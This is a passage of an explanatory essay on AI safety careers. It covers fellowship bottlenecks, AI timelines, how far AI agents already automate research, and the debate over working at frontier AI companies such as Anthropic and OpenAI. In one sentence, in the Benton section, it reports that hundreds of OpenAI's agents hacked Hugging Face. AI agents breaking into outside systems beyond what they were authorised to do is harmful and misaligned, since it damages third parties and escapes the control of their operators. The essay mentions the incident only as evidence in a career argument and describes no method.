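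Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever needs the least training, so employers may demand rare knowledge because they have plenty of applicants. By contrast, he said, technology companies expanded fast during the COVID-19 pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. He asked why more money wasn't going into finding and training managers if they were the real shortage.

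The comparison with technology companies is weak. Many of them laid off large numbers of staff in 2022 and 2023 after hiring too many. A company with 50,000 employees can also absorb a few hundred poor hires more easily than a research group of eight can absorb one.

His point about managers is much stronger, since employers report trouble finding them. But supervising a junior researcher involves both technical direction and ordinary management, and a manager from outside the field can usually take over only the management. Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs four, which limits the researcher to three juniors. If a research manager takes over 1.5 of those four hours, about what a MATS manager in London spent on each fellow, the researcher can supervise four or five. That helps, but the group will still turn away most of its good applicants.

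It is also unclear how scarce supervisors are. For its winter 2026 programme, MATS accepted only 27% of the people who offered to be mentors, compared with all of them in 2022. So plenty of people are willing to supervise, but MATS thinks most of them are less suitable. Kidd says strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows, and that because mentors are unpaid volunteers, they won't accept fellows they haven't chosen. A weaker mentor might still help someone who would otherwise get no training. Kairos seems to think so, as it plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors.

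Barnes's explanation accounts for most of the refusals but doesn't address the complaint about advertising. One commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after the first 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as advertised, but people who have crossed town for nothing won't come back. The commenter proposed that the restaurant keep advertising but tell people how many tacos it has.

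Ula Zarosa, another commenter, doubted that anyone could explain the odds without putting off the rare people organisations need. This is a real drawback, especially if good candidates tend to underrate themselves. But the current approach harms people who leave a stable job or spend 300 hours on applications, and they can't properly weigh up those risks without knowing the odds. One parent of small children wrote that they would simply like to be told if employers could fill their posts with graduates of elite universities.

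The odds of being hired also vary a lot between jobs. In a comment on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff recalled that one of its own jobs drew a record of around 500 applicants. But they bet that many of the 715 jobs then on its job board attracted very few people from the movement. Those jobs aren't necessarily easy to get, because people outside the movement apply too. If employers published how many people applied for each job and how many reached the final round, applicants could see which jobs were crowded. MATS already does this for its fellowship.

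### Shorter trials, standard references and shared lists

Better hiring could save everyone time and let employers take on people they now refuse out of caution, but it can't create more supervisors.

Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials used only to decide whom to hire. They thought this would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship does, though most of the research would be lost. The trials would suit candidates with no references, who could prove themselves directly. But employers in the same interviews complained that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Four weeks may be enough to judge how someone fits into a team, or how fast they write code. People with jobs and families would find it hard to take part, even if the trial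 were paid.

A cheaper option would be a standard form on which mentors rate every fellow for qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence, so that employers could compare fellows across programmes. Such forms would probably be less detailed than they look. When MATS mentors rated fellows on four separate qualities, a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation. Mentors who like their fellows may also inflate the scores, unless employers can see how each mentor has rated others. And the forms wouldn't help people who never get a fellowship.

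Talent Commons, the directory that a Generator resident built, is already a shared list of applicants. Candidates can see everything in their profile and leave at any time. Kairos was testing it with several American organisations in 2026, and hopes it will eventually let people apply to many research programmes with a single application. This could save people like yeedrag from answering similar questions repeatedly, and a programme with more good applicants than places could pass the rest on to other programmes.

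The danger is that programmes might all start relying on the same judgement. Suppose a good applicant has a 20% chance of being accepted by any one programme. If five programmes assess the applicant independently, the chance that at least one accepts them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five use one shared score, the chance stays at 20%. The safest arrangement would be for programmes to share applications and any recommendations, but score applicants independently.

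Rejected applicants could also get more useful letters. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* suggests that every programme should have at least two versions of its rejection letter, with next steps suited to the applicant's level. A beginner's letter might mention an introductory course, while a letter to someone who narrowly missed would say so and list similar programmes that were still open. Many people in both groups now get the same polite refusal and have to guess whether to try again.

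## Is there still time to train before AI does the work?

Someone who narrowly misses a fellowship could spend a few months on a project and reapply, or five years on a doctorate. The better choice depends partly on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If that happens before they finish training, they may be too late to influence it, and AI may already do the work they trained for. But if they skip the doctorate because they assume only three years are left, and there turn out to be 25, they will have given up skills they could have used for most of a career.

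### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why an hour of work can be worth far more at one date than at another. People who work on a problem later understand it better. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety too early may find that they studied the wrong kind of system, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

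Work is better done early when it improves all the work that follows. Changing a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and a degree is more useful at 22 than at 50. Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also needs an early start because it has many stages that must be done in order, so adding people at the end can't speed it up much, though Ord was least sure of this point.

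When Ord wrote this, the median expert in a survey gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He suggested that career advice might shift over the decades from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, his own median date for transformative AI was 2038. He roughly defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

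So the expected date has hardly changed, but about half the time until then has passed. His argument now favours direct research much more than it did in 2014. Researchers also understand the problem better, because they can experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about.

### Three plans and three dates

Ord is very uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and his 80% range runs from three years to 100. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI early, has an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

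The table compares starting work now, after a six-month fellowship, or after a five-year doctorate, if transformative AI arrives in 3, 10 or 25 years and useful work stops then. It assumes that a person does one unit of useful work a year without training, 1.5 after the fellowship and three after the doctorate, but none during the training.

| Plan | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
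| Work now | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Fellowship, then work | 3.75 | 14.25 | 36.75 |
| Doctorate, then work | 0 | 15 | 60 |

On these made-up numbers, the fellowship is always better than starting immediately. The doctorate is useless if only three years are left, about as good as the fellowship with ten, and much better with 25. If all three dates are equally likely, the doctorate averages 25 units, compared with about 18 for the fellowship.

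The table counts a year's work in 2045 as equal to a year's work in 2027, which is probably wrong if the field keeps growing. If the field grows by 25% a year and each person's value falls in proportion, the doctorate yields 4.4 units over 25 years and the fellowship 6.0. But at that rate the field would become about 265 times larger over that period. At 10% a year, the doctorate is ahead again, with 16.6 units to the fellowship's 13.6.

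People also learn on the job. If a former fellow reaches three units a year after five years of work, the fellowship beats the doctorate in every column. But doctoral students often do useful research, and they can leave early if the date seems to be getting closer.

Ord thinks people in the field underrate plans that take years to show results, including doctorates and major career changes. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to show results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

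Some safety researchers think most people should still concentrate on the early dates. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and work aimed at 2028 usually remains useful if AI takes longer. Some of them also expect AI research to be fully automated sooner than Ord's dates suggest. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance within five years should discount the value of a five-year project by half rather than by a fifth.

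### Todd's advice for several timelines

In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. AI companies might automate their own research within a couple of years, leading to AGI by about 2030. Bottlenecks might delay automated research until the early 2030s. Or progress might stall for decades because computing power becomes too expensive.

Todd advises people to weigh all three. A person's ability to help usually grows with experience, while their leverage falls as more people take up the problem. He therefore suggests that most people plan for a date a little later than the shortest scenario. Established professionals, who have less to gain from more preparation, can focus on the next few years. A new student may do better to focus on the 2030s, because someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much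 as a new graduate. In another conversation that month, *Your Biggest Lever* on The Cognitive Revolution, he framed the question as when a person's own impact will peak.

Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year. A student whose ability grows by 40% a year will have 12% more impact next year than this year (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). An official whose ability grows by 5% a year will have 16% less (1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84), so the official has much more reason to act now.

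The reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured these rates, and Todd's factor of 10 to 100 is a guess. His shortest scenario relies mostly on the views of people close to the industry. In February, forecasters whose records he considers among the best told him there was about a 10% chance of automated AI research during 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

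### Can people really enter in three months?

Todd also says that some people can move into the field within months. They take a short course, choose a broad type of work, and ask people at the organisations they like what would make them strong candidates in three months. Then they apply for as many jobs and fellowships as they can, and use any spare time to produce something they can show employers.

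His evidence is that 80,000 Hours has seen "lots of examples", but he doesn't say how many people followed the same steps and failed. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes one success. In summer 2023 its author expected to need a few years to build skills and contacts, but found a policy job three months after leaving software engineering. The author warns that this experience might not generalise. Competition for places has also grown since then.

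Three months is plausible for someone who already has a skill that employers want and mainly needs to learn about AI safety. Others may find out in that time that they need more training. Todd suggests that people who get no offers either spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, such as at a start-up or in government, or help from their existing job by donating or explaining the risks to others.

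### How much of the research does AI already do?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and carry out a large share of routine research tasks at the leading companies. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to believe.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's research organisation already uses 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

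OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The "intern" can therefore do some work that takes days but still needs help with more than half of the work that takes an afternoon.

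Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic has also tested AI directly on safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, several copies of Claude studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each copy got a slightly different starting point, proposed its own experiments and shared the results on a forum. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The copies of Claude reached 97% in 800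 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour.

The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people, if the people worked full time. The agents could also get an automatic score for every idea, which isn't possible for much of safety research. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Another study, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, describes "early positive signals" that AI could automate some of the training that makes models behave well. Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

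All these figures come from companies that sell AI agents, but outside testers see the same trend. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### What happens to junior jobs?

Employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 said AI tools helped senior engineers much more than juniors. Experienced engineers noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it what to change. Juniors often accepted the code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose research directions, work well with others and direct AI systems.

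One of these impressions may already be out of date. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by May 2026. If they are right, a junior who accepts Claude's code now does less damage. But experience still matters for checking the work, since Anthropic finds that agents now produce code faster than people can review it.

If these trends continue, some newcomers may already be too late, especially those who plan to spend years learning to run routine experiments. A student who starts a doctorate now will finish at least three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The target deserves some weight, because OpenAI says it met its previous one on time. But OpenAI plans for people to supervise that system. Kairos and Constellation also argue that motivated juniors can learn fast enough to help even if fewer than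 three years are left, although they run a programme for such people.

### Will judgement become more valuable?

Suppose running experiments takes up 80% of a research project, and judgement (deciding what to run and whether to believe the results) takes up the other 20%. If agents do the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28% as long as before (8% + 20%), so a researcher with good judgement can direct more than three times as many projects. Judgement then takes up about 71% of the time. Todd sees this happening in software, where engineers who each manage about ten agents say they are busier than ever.

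Researchers at their best still show better judgement than AI models, but the models are improving and this advantage may not last. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude preferred a November 2025 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and an April 2026 model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

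Researchers have usually developed judgement by running experiments and seeing which ones fail. Employers who give that work to AI agents will have fewer junior posts where people can learn. But agents could also help beginners learn faster by letting them try in a week what used to take months. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

### Will generalist and policy skills last longer?

Kairos and Constellation think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. If so, people who can run organisations or persuade officials may stay useful for longer than people who run experiments. Todd likewise expects social skills, management and messy practical work to hold their value. Ord's 2014 paper gives another reason to build political influence: people can redirect it if they find they have misjudged the problem.

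But how exposed people are to automation depends more on their tasks than on their job titles. An operations manager who mostly fills in visa forms and does the accounts is more exposed than one who settles disputes between teams. Todd himself uses accounting as an example of work that people may spend less on as AI gets cheaper, because most people need their accounts done only once a year. In policy, agents can draft a memo, but an official may still want to hear the argument from someone they trust. Earning that trust can take years, so a student who enters policy because they expect the work to last is also betting that they have time to earn it.

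### Does headcount still measure the field?

If agents do several days of work for every human day, a count of 1,100 people is a poor measure of how much safety research gets done. Spending on agents also varies widely. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on them. At that rate, one person would use $5.75 million of computing over 250 working days, more than many small nonprofits could afford.

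How AI agents affect the value of one more person depends on whether they need people to direct them. If they do, and AI makes everyone equally more productive, the next person is still worth k/1,100 under logarithmic returns. If agents can work independently, each newcomer adds less. Suppose the field used agents at OpenAI's rate and an agent achieved as much in a day as a person. The agents would then add the equivalent of 3,410 people to the existing 1,100, and a newcomer would be worth k/4,510, about a quarter as much.

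For now, the first case seems closer to the truth, because people still choose the problems and check the results. Todd said in May that METR had about 30 projects it wanted to do but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. It also needed more money for computing, so a useful measure of the field would count both staff and computing money.

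## Should people worried about AI work for the companies building it?

METR and other nonprofits compete for staff with frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable models. These companies usually pay more, and they run some of the largest safety teams in the field. But they are also building the systems that those teams worry about. People who take the danger equally seriously disagree about whether to work there.

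### Three kinds of job

Jobs at these companies fall roughly into safety research, work that makes models more capable, and support for both.

| Kind of job | Example | How it might lower the risk | How it might raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Testing whether a model deceives its users | It finds dangerous behaviour and ways to prevent it | It makes models more useful and the company more trusted |
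| Capability work | Training a larger model | It keeps a careful company ahead of careless ones | It brings dangerous AI closer |
| Support | Recruitment, finance, sales | It gives safety staff more time, if they are the ones it supports | It helps the whole company grow faster |

Arguments for or against working at an AI company often apply to some jobs but not others. The need to make AI systems safe is a reason to join a safety team, but not to sell subscriptions. A company's recklessness is a good reason not to raise money for it, but a poor reason to turn down a job protecting its models from theft, since the thieves may be even more reckless.

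The main published advice on these jobs is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the charity substantially updated in August 2024. It draws on three surveys of people with relevant expertise, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, security, some kinds of governance, and the design of rules for releasing models safely. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, including capability research, sales, communications and general operations, unless they trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

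These jobs overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped invent the method to make models easier to control, but it also made models much better products and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk overall even when it has this side effect, though experts disagree about which research does.

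Capability jobs also differ in how much they hasten transformative AI. Training larger models on more data probably hastens it most. Building an application on top of a finished model has a weaker effect, although a popular product attracts investment that can pay for the next model. The job someone applies for can also change, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles during hiring.

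### What can people do by joining?

Safety researchers inside a company can study stronger models than outsiders can, with more computing power and closer contact with the people who train them. But the company controls what they find. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which argues against joining any of the leading companies, warns that a strict contract may stop researchers from taking an important safety discovery elsewhere. The companies publish a good deal of safety research, so the problem is probably worst for discoveries with commercial value.

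A short placement gives someone access to an AI company without a permanent commitment. In autumn 2026 Anthropic advertised a residency of six weeks to six months for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. It pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks.

Employees may also be able to influence how their company behaves, and other companies may then copy what it does. In summer 2023, Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which tied the development of stronger models to stricter safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year. But these policies are voluntary, and a company under pressure can weaken them.

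Most employees have little power over such decisions, and even senior ones don't always get their way. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very powerful AI. The team reportedly didn't get it, several senior members left in spring 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Staff have more power when they act together, but they don't always use it for safety. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. He returned after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board.

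A junior researcher should expect less influence than any of these people had. 80,000 Hours says that wanting to change a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join, and that complaints carry more weight from someone who is very good at the job. Safety staff are also a small minority. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025. Even if there are now 200, they would make up less than 4% of its 5,300 employees.

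Another argument for joining is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better if a careful company does. A leading company can test the most advanced models, warn governments about what it finds and use its own AI for safety research. If that is right, even capability and support jobs at the most careful company could be useful. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that this is enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build such a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

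People also join for the skills and the income. An engineer can learn more about AI in two years at a frontier company than almost anywhere else, and can donate much of the salary. But governments and independent testing groups may worry about hiring someone who still owns shares in a company they would be evaluating.

### What harm could they do?

The main reason to stay away is that most jobs at these companies bring powerful AI closer and leave less time to make it safe. Even a salesperson who has no part in training models contributes, because the revenue from a large customer pays for more training.

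One reply is that a single person adds very little to such a large effort. A respondent to an 80,000 Hours survey noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more capability researcher would have increased the total by only 1/6,000. Adding one person to a safety field of 1,100 increases it by 1/1,100, more than five times as much in proportion. On this view, someone could gain skills in capability research and do far more good in safety later.

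The calculation probably understates the harm of capability work. Few of those 6,000 people were training the largest models. If about 1,000 people did the work that mattered most, one more would have added 1/1,000 to it, which is about as much as a newcomer adds to safety work. The comparison also assumes that 1% more capability research does no more harm than 1% more safety research does good, and nobody knows whether that is true. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical work. It also gives little weight to the argument that someone else would take the job anyway, since an employer who makes an offer expects that person to do the job better than the runner-up, and doing a harmful job better can do more harm.

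Slower progress now might also lead to faster progress later. If the world keeps making more chips while research on AI stalls, developers could use all of those chips at once when research resumes, and society would have less time to adapt. OpenAI has used a version of this argument to defend developing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman weakened the argument by trying to increase the supply of chips.

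Safety staff may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. One academic came to trust OpenAI more through writing a report on trustworthy AI with its policy researchers, and later thought the report had probably improved the company's reputation with others too. Meanwhile, without those researchers' knowledge, OpenAI was using contracts under which staff could lose their shares if they criticised it after leaving. It stopped in May 2024 after a public outcry. A safety researcher can reduce this problem by criticising the company in public, but that is easier for someone with savings and other job offers.

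Pay and colleagues can gradually change what people believe. Companies often reward staff for staying, and some employees find it hard to leave even when they think they should. Someone whose friends all work at the same company may start to find its plans more reasonable than they are. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a similar complaint about the whole movement. But employees' new beliefs could also be correct, since insiders know things that outsiders don't. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, save enough to quit, and regularly check whether they are still doing the work they joined to do.

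### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher, explained his decision to change employers in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published that November. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he had led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He said he would help Anthropic design Claude's "constitution" or "model spec", a document that describes the character and behaviour the company wants its AI to have.

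Carlsmith thought the new job might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident. The work suited his background, and he wanted to see how AI development really happens after years of writing about it from a distance. But he recognised a serious objection to this particular job, which is that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, and a better document won't help with those.

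He replied that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, like King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He added that the wording may matter in the many cases that will fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and that the document could also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. These replies show that the work could be useful, but not that it is more useful than research on getting AI to obey at all. His case for the job therefore relies heavily on his personal fit for it.

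He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try yet. He thought the only real justification for trying was that someone else would otherwise do it.

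Carlsmith nevertheless believed that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because he felt worse about the future when he imagined the same industry without it. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he warned that the thought experiment can mislead, since without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, perhaps safety work elsewhere. He didn't think his decision depended on the answer, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation if their own work pushes in a better direction. He thought some safety researchers at other companies were doing this.

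Some argue that worried people should campaign from outside for limits on AI development. He replied that the world needs both limits and better safety techniques, because a pause mostly buys time to develop the techniques. He also thought insiders could support limits by sharing evidence of danger. He had no similar reply to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and accepted that he was making this problem worse.

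Before joining, he took some practical precautions. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he could no longer write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also published his main views on AI, so that he and others could see whether those views changed.

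Money was harder to deal with. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. One reader asked why he would take shares at all, since someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith noted that he already owned stock in other AI companies, but conceded that an insider with influence over safety decisions can affect the value of their shares much more directly. The reader's question has become more pressing since Anthropic's record share listing.

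Another reader thought the post read like a full justification for refusing the job, and suggested Carlsmith work towards an international treaty on AI instead. Someone else replied that Carlsmith weighed the same objections differently. Outsiders can't settle this, because he chose not to explain how he compared Anthropic with his other options, although he said much of his uncertainty came from that comparison.

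His case is also a poor guide for most applicants. He was well known, had published for years and could negotiate his terms. A new graduate who joins as an engineer can adopt his rule about leaving, but probably can't get the same agreement about public writing.

Less than a year later, Benton (2026) made the opposite move, announcing in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was joining METR. He believes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. Benton and Carlsmith seem to agree about most of the dangers. They differ mainly over whether one more safety researcher can do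 more about them inside a company or by checking companies from outside.

### The dispute over OpenAI's job adverts

Someone who joins a frontier company decides only for themselves, but a careers charity that advertises the company's jobs may influence thousands of people. In July 2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called on 80,000 Hours to stop listing any jobs at OpenAI. Raemon's reasons included the broken promise of computing power, the contracts that silenced former staff, and a former board member's account of Altman misleading the board. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought doing so took so much skill and inside knowledge that no public job board should send people there.

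Conor Barnes, who runs the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety. But he argued that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer, and that even if OpenAI were reckless, security staff who prevented the theft of its models would make the world safer. He added that about a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to jobs directly related to safety or security. As recently as February 2024, a member of its staff had said that non-safety jobs at the leading companies could be the best step for some readers.

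Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a job that was safety work only in name. Raemon thought one advert for an alignment researcher was more likely than not to be for capability work with a safety label. Barnes relied mostly on how the team described its goals, which he didn't expect to be a straightforward lie. He said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it made its stated goal less focused on safety. These tests are reasonable, but a new employee could spend a year in the wrong job before the team failed the first one.

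Another commenter doubted that the listings did any good, arguing that anyone capable of important safety work at OpenAI already knows it exists, so an advert mostly persuades undecided people by implying that 80,000 Hours approves. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed separating employers that the charity was happy to support from those where it recommended only particular jobs. Casual readers would have learned more from that than from a disclaimer.

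80,000 Hours kept OpenAI's safety and security jobs on its board. Within two days it had reworded the notice accompanying them, and in August it added a list of concerns about OpenAI to its review of frontier companies. Raemon called the new notice an improvement but still thought it insufficient.

The argument returned in 2025, when 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel. A viewer followed its links to the job board and found that three of the first five jobs listed were at frontier companies. Barnes said the board didn't list capability jobs at those companies, or jobs where a person could do good only by doing the work badly. The policy matters more now that AI takes up more of the board. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), 80,000 Hours says it has removed mid-career and senior jobs unrelated to transformative AI but kept junior ones that build useful skills.

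### "Not a safe AI company"

By autumn 2026, Anthropic faced the most criticism of the AI companies, although many safety researchers had long considered it the best of them. On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to AI risk then surged, partly because the chief executives of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

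The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares. Its signatories say Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

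Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the more specific charges that the organisers made alongside it:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its responsible scaling policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include Soares, several university AI safety researchers, leaders of groups that want to pause AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on what the company should do, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether safety researchers should work there.

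In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson replies that Anthropic remains true to its vision and wants to start a "race to the top", pushing other companies to compete on safety by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. This explains why Anthropic wants to be a leading AI company, but it doesn't answer the charges about the weakened policy or the lobbying.

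Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If the pause costs Anthropic sales, it is better evidence of caution than a promise. But the signatories object mainly to self-improving AI, and a company can still use an unreleased model to build its successor.

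Some outside observers have mixed views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with taking bold stands despite real harm to itself and building a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. He judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure Anthropic's bill was better than no bill, because it would have overridden many state laws.

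Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic depends partly on how hard the safety problem is. If careful engineers can solve it with methods like Anthropic's, the company looks valuable. If the problem is much harder, a slightly more careful company may still cause the same disaster, despite its better reputation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". This may be partly because Anthropic is in the lead, and the leading company is the most likely to build a dangerous system first, even if it takes more care than its rivals.

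If the critics are right about Anthropic, the case for capability and support jobs there mostly fails, because it depends on trusting the company, but the case for security jobs still holds. Safety research is harder to judge, since it might still prevent a disaster but would also add to the reputation that the signatories call misleading. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, but former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its culture as it has grown. People who join now therefore can't assume that their colleagues share their worries about AI.

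### Do safety programmes supply capability teams?

The skills and contacts people gain from a safety fellowship are also useful for capability work. Some people worry that donors who pay for more safety researchers are partly paying to train capability researchers, whom the companies could afford to train themselves.

There are few public figures on this. Anthropic says it has hired over 35% of its past fellows into full-time safety work, so those people at least didn't start in capability research. With more than 200 fellows so far, that suggests around 70 hires, or fewer if the latest cohorts don't yet count as past fellows. But the figure doesn't show what they do two years later, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

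In the 2024 alumni survey by MATS, a programme that no AI company runs, 78% of respondents were working on alignment. At most 22%, or about 16 people, could therefore have been working mainly on capabilities, and some of those were presumably studying or doing unrelated jobs. However, alumni who had moved into capability work may have been less willing to answer a safety programme's survey. The survey also doesn't show how much of the alignment work made models more capable as a side effect.

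Anthropic's residency shows how easily recruitment for AI safety can mix with recruitment for AI research in general. It invites people to move into making AI safe and beneficial, but its stated aim is for every resident to be able to continue in "AI research" full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere. It doesn't require a background in machine learning, so some residents may be entering AI for the first time, and nothing obliges them to stay in safety.

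A programme can do good overall even if some of its graduates go into capability work. Suppose that of 100 graduates, 70 go into safety, 10 go into capability work and 20 leave the field, and that none of them would have worked in AI otherwise. The programme does good overall unless each capability worker does more than seven times as much harm as each safety worker does good. If half of the 70 would have entered safety anyway, the threshold falls to 3.5 times. But if the 10 would have gone into capability work anyway, which is plausible for strong engineers, the programme isn't responsible for the harm they do. To find out what graduates would have done otherwise, programmes would have to compare them with applicants they narrowly rejected, as Thomas-Walters proposed, and continue the comparison for several years, including for graduates who leave safety.

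## Has effective altruism steered people well?

Nobody can observe what the AI safety field would be like if effective altruism had never promoted it. The evidence is mostly career changes that 80,000 Hours has tracked, employers' reports of whom they hired, and surveys of effective altruists. Nearly all of it comes from inside the movement, including some of the most damaging findings.

### What does 80,000 Hours count?

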